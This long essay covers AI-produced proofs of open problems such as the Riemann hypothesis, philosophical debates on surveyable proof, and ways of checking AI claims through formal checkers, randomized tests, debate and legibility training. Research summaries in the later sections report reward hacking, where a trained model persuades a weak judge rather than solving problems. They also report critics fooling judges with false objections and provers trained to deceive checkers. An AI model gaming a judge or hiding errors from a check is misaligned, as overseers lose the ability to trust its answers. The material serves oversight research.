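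Jeremy Avigad, who directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, was more positive. He thought the release clearly contained "major advances" and that mathematicians would learn a lot from working out how to translate between Lean and ordinary proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers for now as something like research findings or raw data rather than finished results.

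Litt's suggestion fits the evidence well. Ramanujan's unproved formulas were also a kind of raw data, but he asked Hardy to look at only about 120 of them. OpenAI announced proofs of hundreds of open problems at once.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians that includes Peter Scholze, called for a boycott of OpenAI. It said the release was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". Tao reposted the statement on his blog.

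### Who does the checking

An algebraic topologist complained to Quanta Magazine that mathematicians now had to either check everything OpenAI produced or accept that the conjectures were proved. "We simply don't have the resources to correct the record", the topologist said.

At the eight to ten hours per paper that Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported, refereeing 722 papers would take roughly 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. Those hours would cover only the usual kind of refereeing, which trusts the author with the routine steps. That trust is harder to justify when possibly nobody at OpenAI has gone through the argument. The work would also fall on the few specialists who can judge each paper, who did not ask for it and would get little credit.

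Alpöge's release required much less work from other people. He and Claude had already written out every step, and he had used a statement that experts had approved beforehand. Volunteers had to provide powerful computers and some of their time, but they could find out whether the proof was worth studying without spending months reading it. The Riemann hypothesis was also the most famous open problem in mathematics, so many people volunteered to compile the code. Fewer would probably do so for the 200th paper in a batch.

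A formal proof still has to be explained. Anthropic's staff did much of the work of shortening the Riemann proof, but Rubinstein wrote his guide at Waterloo and other academics made the online maps. These academics chose to help because the result is so important. A 17-million-line proof of a less important theorem might never be explained, even if people were certain the theorem was true.

A company could reduce the burden on others before it publishes. It could have other AI models search the papers for errors, as readers did with Masullo's draft. If a paper comes with Lean code, the company could state exactly which theorem the code proves and use Mathlib's definitions where they exist. It could also hold back papers whose arguments are too vague for a specialist to test. These steps would take much less work for OpenAI than for hundreds of mathematicians, who each have to work out what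 a paper claims.

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. Many early AI results in mathematics appeared there. After the October release, he announced major changes to the site to discourage people from using the problems as a scoreboard. He wants visitors to pay more attention to why the results are true.

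## Whether a proof that nobody follows gives knowledge

When mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, almost nobody could explain why the hypothesis is true. Philosophers have argued about whether such a proof can give anyone knowledge since the 1970s, when the computer proof of the four colour theorem started the debate. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Kenneth Appel's account of an early talk about that proof. Listeners over 40 would not believe that a computer proof could be correct, while those under 40 doubted any proof with 700 pages of hand calculations.

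### Tymoczko on surveyable proofs

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the four colour theorem has to change what they mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument roughly like this:

1. A traditional proof convinces people, can take the form of a formal proof, and is surveyable, meaning that people can look through it and check it.
2. Nobody could check the computer's part of the four colour proof in a lifetime.
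3. Mathematicians trust that part because of what experience has taught them about computers.
4. The proof therefore contains something like an experiment, and mathematicians know the theorem a posteriori (partly from observation) rather than a priori (by reasoning alone).

Tymoczko used "surveyable" loosely, sometimes for seeing a whole proof at a glance and sometimes for checking every step. Secco and Pereira use Bradley Bassler's distinction, in which a proof is locally surveyable if a reader can check each step and globally surveyable if a reader can see why the steps together prove the result. Appel and Haken's proof was only globally surveyable, because readers could follow its overall plan but could not check all the cases themselves. The Riemann proof was neither when it came out, though the three-stage outline has since made it partly surveyable in the global sense.

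Surveyability also depends on how much work people have put into shortening a proof, as Luke Sernau's team did with the Riemann proof. If an argument had to be surveyable to count as a proof, editing could turn it into one. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the text is about 60,000 pages long and that Levent Alpöge later called the reported figure of 250,000 pages of prose a joke.

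Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that his third step applies to ordinary mathematics too. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on the ink staying in place and their memory of the multiplication table. If trusting a computer brings an experiment into a proof, so does trusting paper, and the four colour theorem was not the first to rest on one. Tymoczko could still reply that computers are less familiar instruments, but the question would then be how reliable they are. Dag Prawitz, who agreed that the theorem is known only a posteriori, thought a computer's report of a proof could be more trustworthy than a person's.

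Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Womack develops this point in *The Crucial Role of Proof* (1993), distinguishing whether an argument is a proof from whether anyone can recognise it as one. Womack adds that surveyability and formalisability often conflict, since the details a machine needs can make an argument too long for a person to follow.

Heegner's paper supports Teller and Womack. His argument was essentially correct in 1952, and nothing in it changed when Birch and others confirmed it in the late 1960s. But a reader deciding in 1955 whether to believe Heegner would still have needed some evidence that the argument was a proof, and Teller and Womack's distinction does not provide it.

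### Burge on memory, testimony and computers

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer need not make mathematical knowledge empirical. His argument starts from memory. When you reach line 100 of a deduction, you rely on your memory of line 1, yet nobody says this makes the deduction an experiment. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge considers memory "purely preservative" here because it keeps a belief available without adding to the reasons for it.

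Burge thought that understanding what other people tell us works in much the same way. If so, you could know a theorem a priori because somebody who had proved it told you. He later extended the argument to computers, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*.

The argument depends on the distinction between justification and entitlement, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* describes. People have a justification for a belief when they can cite good reasons for it, but they can be entitled to a belief without such reasons. For example, most adults are entitled to believe that 7 × 8 = 56, though few remember when they last checked it.

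An entitlement lapses when there is a specific reason for doubt. AI models have written fluent but wrong proofs, so nobody is entitled to believe a theorem on a model's report alone. People accepted the Riemann proof because of Andrew Sutherland's checks and others like them. Anyone can cite those checks as reasons, and they include observations of what particular computers did. Burge's argument applies better to a pocket calculator than to Alpöge's proof. Knowledge of the Riemann hypothesis is for now partly a posteriori, as Prawitz said of the four colour theorem, but that does not make it less secure.

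### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on social processes

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against using machines to prove programs correct. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result, not simply because a proof exists. This social process also exposes many mistakes. Nobody examines a machine's verification of a program this way, because it is long and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the word "VERIFIED". They thought that word could not replace the social process.

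"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was right that people would not read formal verifications, but it overestimated how well mathematicians catch errors by reading each other's proofs, and it underestimated what machines could check. Readers missed the mistakes in Kempe's proof and Voevodsky's lemma for years, and the false assertion in the classification of finite simple groups came to light only through a formal proof.

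Georges Gonthier, who formalised the four colour theorem, instead presents formalisation in *Formal Proof* as a way of making people understand why a proof works. Peter Scholze came to understand the proof of his theorem on liquid vector spaces this way. But this understanding depends on people taking part in the formalisation, and no person wrote the 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis.

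The social process has partly moved from refereeing proofs to discussing and correcting the definitions in Mathlib, looking for bugs in kernels and writing competing kernels. This work is easier to reuse than a referee's, because one sound kernel can check thousands of theorems.

Machines can also help with the kind of reading that De Millo and his colleagues valued. Brian Conrad had spent months reading Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft and was optimistic about it. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis Masullo set out to prove.

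In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), Lipton wrote that he believed Appel and Haken's proof, but not from first-hand knowledge. Like most people, he relied on others who had checked it.

### Proofs with a one-in-a-billion risk

If reliability were all that mattered, mathematicians should accept some arguments that they reject. The philosopher Don Fallis made this point in several papers, using the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers as an example.

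You can test whether 221 is prime by choosing a smaller number a and finding the remainders when a⁵⁵ and a¹¹⁰ are divided by 221. (The exponents come from halving 220 until the result is odd.) If 221 were prime, either the first remainder would be 1 or one of the two would be 220. For a = 2 the remainders are 128 and 30, so 221 is not prime (it is 13 × 17). But for a = 21 they are 200 and 220, so 221 passes the test even though it is not prime.

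Michael Rabin proved that a number that is not prime passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible choices of *a*. The chance that it passes for 20 random choices is therefore less than one in a trillion. Even if the odds were initially 1,000 to 1 against the number being prime, the chance that it is not prime after 20 passes is below one in a billion. Few long proofs are that reliable, but mathematicians will not publish as a theorem that the number is prime.

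Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looks for a goal that would explain this. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, summarises why Fallis thinks the obvious candidates fail:

- Proofs give certainty. But long proofs often contain mistakes, and nobody was certain of every step in the classification of finite simple groups.
- Proofs give certainty as long as nobody has made a mistake. But published proofs leave out steps. Nobody published a full proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem until decades after he announced it.
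- Proofs give a priori knowledge. But people who check long proofs rely on paper and computers, too.
- Proofs explain why a theorem holds. But journals publish the first proof of an important result even if it explains very little.

Easwaran accepts all this for the sake of argument and offers another explanation, which he calls transferability. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the proof's steps, without having to trust the author about where they came from.

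The Miller–Rabin test lacks this property. For example, 221 is composite but passes the test for exactly six values of a (1, 21, 47, 174, 200 and 220). An author could publish these six calculations as evidence that 221 is prime, and every line would be correct. The evidence is worthless because the author selected values that pass instead of choosing them at random, and a reader can't see that from the text.

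Readers could repeat the test with their own random numbers, but Easwaran says this would give them new evidence rather than the author's proof. Jackson (2009) replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that such arguments meet any suitable definition of transferability. Fallis answers in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject these arguments completely.

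Fallis has a good point. Transferability is a reason to prefer ordinary proofs, but mathematicians could still publish non-transferable ones under a different label. Easwaran does not insist that they are right to refuse. He thinks mathematicians might learn much more, with a small loss of quality, if they accepted repeatable experiments as scientists do.

### Is a Lean file transferable?

Easwaran thought computer proofs were transferable in principle but close to the borderline. A large Lean file satisfies only one of the two parts of his definition of transferability.

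It does not matter where the steps came from. The file would be just as good if Claude had found the Riemann proof by luck and Alpöge had been dishonest about how they worked. With six hand-picked values of a, the origin does matter. Accepting the file also requires less trust in other people than accepting the original classification of finite simple groups, in which mathematicians relied on one another's results.

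Under the other part of the definition, considering the steps should convince an expert. No one can consider 17 million lines, and reading a sample would not help much. If a single line were wrong, someone who read 1,000 lines at random would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of seeing it. People are convinced instead because the kernel accepts the proof. They can run the kernel themselves rather than take the author's word for the result, but they have to trust the kernel's programmers and the computer it runs on.

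A Lean file removes the need to trust the author, which is the purpose Easwaran gives for transferability, but reading it is not what convinces people. The papers in OpenAI's October release that Mihalis Dafermos found too vague to follow were worse in both respects, since he would have had to take their conclusions on trust.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

William Thurston would have found this discussion too narrow. In 1994 he criticised a popular picture in which mathematicians start from definitions and axioms and look for a path to each theorem, because it does not explain where the questions come from. He thought mathematicians were trying to find better ways of thinking.

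Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls a thought experiment from a 1999 essay by Yehuda Rav, who imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought this would be a disaster because mathematicians would get answers without the methods, constructions and links to other problems that proofs contain.

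Alpöge's file offers more than PYTHIAGORA would, because it contains an argument that people and machines can analyze. McBurnett reports that Axiom extended the method within ten days to a version of the hypothesis for families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, working with Claude, wrote a 73-page account that identifies exactly which steps it takes on trust. Rav's worry applies more to theorems that nobody finds interesting enough to explain.

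In August 2026 Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on "proof digestion", meaning explaining, refereeing and publishing results and working them into the standard theory. He suggested that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it.

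Tao's rule, applied strictly, would have kept the Riemann proof unpublished while Alpöge worked through it alone, so nobody else could have shortened or extended it. The rule makes more sense for deciding who gets a journal article and the credit that goes with it. Similarly, McBurnett quotes the view of Pavel Etingof, who consults for Anthropic, and Slava Gerovitch that teaching and exposition should now be the activities that "do bring recognition".

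Tao also warns that polished AI writing can make a proof harder to learn from. It can make the hardest step look as routine as the rest, whereas human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down.

### The word "proof" and what one may rely on

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that the Riemann result is a proof in the full sense. They hold that proofs are special because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, anyone competent can check a proof alone. They argue that proofs have been able to do this because people can understand them and share their ideas, a condition that millions of lines nobody understands don't meet.

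The first part of De Toffoli and Duede's argument counts in favour of Lean as much as against it, because someone who runs a kernel does not have to take Alpöge's word. The second part describes how proofs have worked historically, but does not show that they must work that way. It also matters how strictly one takes "in principle". If a proof must already be understood, Heegner's paper was not a proof in 1955, but if people only need to be able to understand it eventually, the 76,000-line version may well qualify. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they say that the result gave people little insight.

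Nesterov (2026) begins *Can AI truly prove anything?* with a definition he credits to David Hilbert, under which a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from A and "A implies B". By that standard the Riemann file is a proof, whether or not anyone understands it. After the four colour theorem was proved, Swart (1980) proposed a compromise, a new category between conjecture and theorem.

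The opposing view is that correctness and understanding are separate goods, and that the Riemann release delivered correctness. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, wrote that we now know the hypothesis is true even if we don't know the "hows" or "whys". This seems right, and most of what De Toffoli, Duede and Tao say is compatible with it. They disagree with Romero about what counts as a finished proof and how much there is to celebrate, but neither disagreement is a reason to doubt the theorem. Tymoczko's third step and the worry about kernels are different, because they concern how far to trust the evidence.

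The Miller–Rabin test is a practical example of relying on the theorem. Gary Miller's original 1976 version used no random numbers. He showed that testing small values of a is enough if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later proved, under the same hypothesis, that testing every value up to 2(ln n)² is enough, where n is the number being tested. For a 100-digit number, that is at most about 106,000 values.

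Before November, passing the test for every value on the list proved a number prime only on the assumption that the hypothesis held. Alpöge's code removes that assumption. Because the list is fixed, an author can no longer pick convenient values. Anyone who doubts the result can compare the test's answers with those of slower methods that do not use the hypothesis. A single disagreement would mean an error in the calculation or the theorem. A number theorist can make this comparison without deciding whether to call the Lean file a proof.

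## AI claims that no proof checker can test

Lean could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already written the hypothesis in code. Most AI claims have no such formal statement. You can't write in Lean that a protein will stick to its target in a test tube, or that a physicist is working on the wrong problem. How much people can trust such a claim depends on what they can check. Some answers are easy to test even when they were very hard to find, and a quick random test can sometimes replace repeating a long calculation. For many other claims, people can only weigh arguments, and in experiments AI debaters have helped them less than one might hope.

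### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The best recent example comes from mathematics, though nobody needed a proof checker for it. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map magnifies small regions near each point, and here it is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that another polynomial map can always undo a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

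On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, posted a counterexample he had found with Claude. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, in which he thanked the model for working during the World Cup final. His map sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

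2x − 3x²y − x³z

A computer algebra program can confirm in moments that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and you can check the rest by hand. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0): (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). At the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to three different points.

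Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day or so. But anyone who knew some algebra could already be sure the map was a counterexample, regardless of how Claude had found it or whether its account of the search was accurate.

An explanation followed within days. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, describes how David Speyer traced the map to the tangent lines of a plane curve. Three tangents to this curve pass through a typical point of the plane, so most points can be described in three ways by a tangent and a position along it. The map that takes a tangent and position to the point they describe has a varying determinant, but adding a third variable and changing coordinates makes the determinant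 constant. In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) showed how one could have searched for an example starting from x + x²y + x³z, a simple expression much like the third line of Alpöge's map.

The check is this easy because the claim was that a certain map exists. The conjecture is still open for two variables, and if it is true in that case, no list of points can prove it. Conclusions drawn from a checked answer may also be hard to check. Less than 15 hours after Alpöge's post, somebody submitted a largely AI-generated physics paper claiming to derive results about quantum field theory from the counterexample. Peter Woit, in *Various and Sundry*, called the paper "completely worthless" but not obviously different from many others in the field.

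### Protein designs in the laboratory

An experiment can check an AI's claim, much as substituting numbers can check a formula. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes small proteins designed to bind to five human proteins, including PD-L1, which some tumours use to evade the immune system. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that laboratory tests of 322 designs found evidence of binding for 35, or 10.9%.

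凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that every target had at least one success. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%, though in a different experiment. OpenAI's models did much better at redesigning parts of existing antibodies. In two tests, 70% and 66% of the new versions bound.

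An 11% success rate is useful here because a laboratory can test many designs at once and discard the failures. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of working, a batch of 20 would include at least one success about 90% of the time. The same rate would be terrible for proofs that each took a specialist months to read.

Success rates also depend on whether they count targets or designs. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), Claude produced working designs for 14 of 15 targets in an August experiment. This isn't comparable with the 11% figure, which counts designs. Counted by target, OpenAI's result was five out of five. Both experiments tested binding, which is only an early step towards a working drug.

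### Testing a calculation without repeating it

An AI model might multiply two square tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, each with 10,000 rows, and report that the product is C. The ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications, so repeating it to check C would take as much work as the original calculation. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster test. It multiplies B by a random list r of 0s and 1s, then multiplies A by the result. It also multiplies C by r and compares the two answers. If C is correct, they always agree.

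For a small example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the model reports 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Found |
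| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Found |

If an entry in C is wrong, at least half of all possible lists r expose the error, so a random choice finds it at least half the time. Changing the digit of r that multiplies the wrong entry's column from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers in that row, so the gap can't be zero both times.

After 20 rounds with fresh random lists, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. For the large matrices, 20 rounds take at most 6 billion multiplications, or 0.6% of the original work.

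This guarantee holds however the model calculated C, even if the errors were deliberate, as long as the model could not predict r. If it could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column without being detected. The Miller–Rabin test for primes has the same weakness when the author chooses the numbers.

Interactive proofs extend the idea to much more complicated claims. A powerful prover answers a series of questions from a checker who has little computing power but can make random choices. Suppose the prover claims that x + xy + 2 adds up to 12 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 11. The checker asks for a formula that gives the sum over both values of y for any x. The correct formula is 3x + 4, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11, so the prover has to defend 12 with a false formula, such as 4x + 4.

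The checker now picks a random x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 24, but the two terms for x = 5 add up to 7 + 12 = 19. Since the true and false formulas agree only at x = 0, almost any choice would have exposed the error. With 60 variables the sum has more than a billion billion terms, but the checker needs only about 60 rounds like this one.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The checker must do its own small calculations correctly and keep each random choice secret until it asks the question that uses it. The prover must also be able to produce the answers, which may be much harder than solving the original problem.

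A proof checker can test a claim only if it is stated exactly. An MIT lecture on "self-proving" models applies interactive proofs to a language model's individual answers, so that a user would not have to rely on the model's average accuracy. But this requires a mathematical definition of the correct answer, and nobody has one for good legal advice.

### Debate before a less informed judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a similar exchange in ordinary language. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. A judge who can't follow a long argument may still be able to decide the one small point the debaters disagree on. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), debate could in theory settle any PSPACE question for a judge with limited time, but only if both sides argue perfectly.

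*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 507 people. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general subject. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

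| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but questioning a single adviser did not. Even after a debate, individual judges were wrong in about four cases out of ten, while guessing between the two possible answers would be wrong in five. That error rate is far too high for accepting an important claim. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller improvement from debate, 6.9%, for claims about COVID-19, and again none from a single adviser.

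Other experiments with AI judges also had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

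Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train a model, but the model may then learn to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this when they trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The judge accepted more and more of the Gemini model's answers while fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic largely prevented the decline and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%.

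Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic's objections to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

### Making solutions easier to follow

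A model can also learn to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics problems in two roles. The honest role wrote correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, and the deceptive role wrote wrong solutions that would fool it. The checker trained against both. People working under time pressure became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones. By contrast, training the model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to judge.

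The model trained to write checkable solutions got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method.

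Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They counted a rewrite as faithful if it kept the same final answer, so its reasoning could differ from the original's.

People can sometimes learn from a model that gives no explanation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game. They kept patterns that were missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, along with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting was, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side.

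Afterwards, all four grandmasters were better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions built on the same ideas. The test was very small, and it measured agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero's wins were the reason to think its moves were good, but a new idea in mathematics or medicine may have no comparable measure of success.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

Experiments on judging need a known right answer, and for hard questions experts' answers have become a less reliable standard. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and confirmed that Astra's answers were correct.

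*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined AI answers that six standard tests had marked wrong. In the three tests based on existing exercises and exams, the error was in the question, the reference solution or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it.

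Both groups mainly rechecked model answers that had been marked wrong, so they could have missed cases where a model and the reference solution gave the same wrong answer. That seems unlikely when the answer is a complicated number, unless both relied on the same mistaken paper. Still, when an expert and a good model disagree, there is now reason to check both calculations, not just the model's.

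### Which historical methods carry over

A good track record is evidence for new claims of the same kind. Astra solved 49 of 50 problems with one attempt at each, which is a strong reason to trust its next calculation of this kind, although its true success rate could still be about 90%. Its score is a much weaker reason to trust its opinion on which theory to pursue. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists have to find a good question before they can calculate anything, and that in their experience agents are poor at switching to a better problem when the original is too hard.

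Hardy could tell what Ramanujan had never learned, but it is harder to tell what an AI model doesn't know. GPT-6 models got 98% of the physics calculations right and 11% of the binding proteins, and neither figure would have helped anyone predict the other. People also need a model's track record most for the kinds of claims they can't check, and they can't build one for those claims.

Successful use can also be evidence for an AI claim when failures show up quickly. If a protein does not bind to its target, one experiment can show it. Use is much less informative when mistakes are rare, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Decades of use did not expose the error in Roby's proof. If a government adopts an economic policy that an AI model recommended and the economy then grows, the growth may have other causes.

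Questioning the author seems even more promising with AI, because a model answers at once and can be questioned indefinitely, but the person asking may be unable to check the answers. Members of de Branges's seminar in Leningrad could check every answer he gave. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the people who questioned a single adviser knew little about the subject, and they did not become more accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer are usually in the same position. It adds that in an earlier study with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

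The most useful questions to ask a model are requests for something the questioner can test, such as a worked special case or a prediction that would fail if the claim were false. The questioner can then check the answer, much as Gautschi checked de Branges's polynomials. Asking the model whether it is sure achieves little, because the answer gives the questioner nothing to check.

A second derivation can also help check these claims, as long as it is independent of the first. If three readers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. But three copies of one model may miss mostly the same errors, and could together still miss nearly 10%.

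Carro and colleagues' results suggest that adding more copies of an AI judge does little to improve accuracy, though they did not measure shared errors directly. Groups of three to seven judges were not significantly more accurate after the debate than before it. When all the judges in a group were alike, a minority with the right answer was more likely to give in than a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in mixed groups.

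Models from different companies make a better second opinion, though they were trained on much of the same text. In the physics test, agents based on models from five companies all failed the one problem that Astra missed. A user can make the check more independent by withholding the first model's solution, since a second model that has seen it may repeat it. The user can also ask for a different method and compare intermediate results as well as the conclusion, as readers could with Stark's proof and Heegner's.
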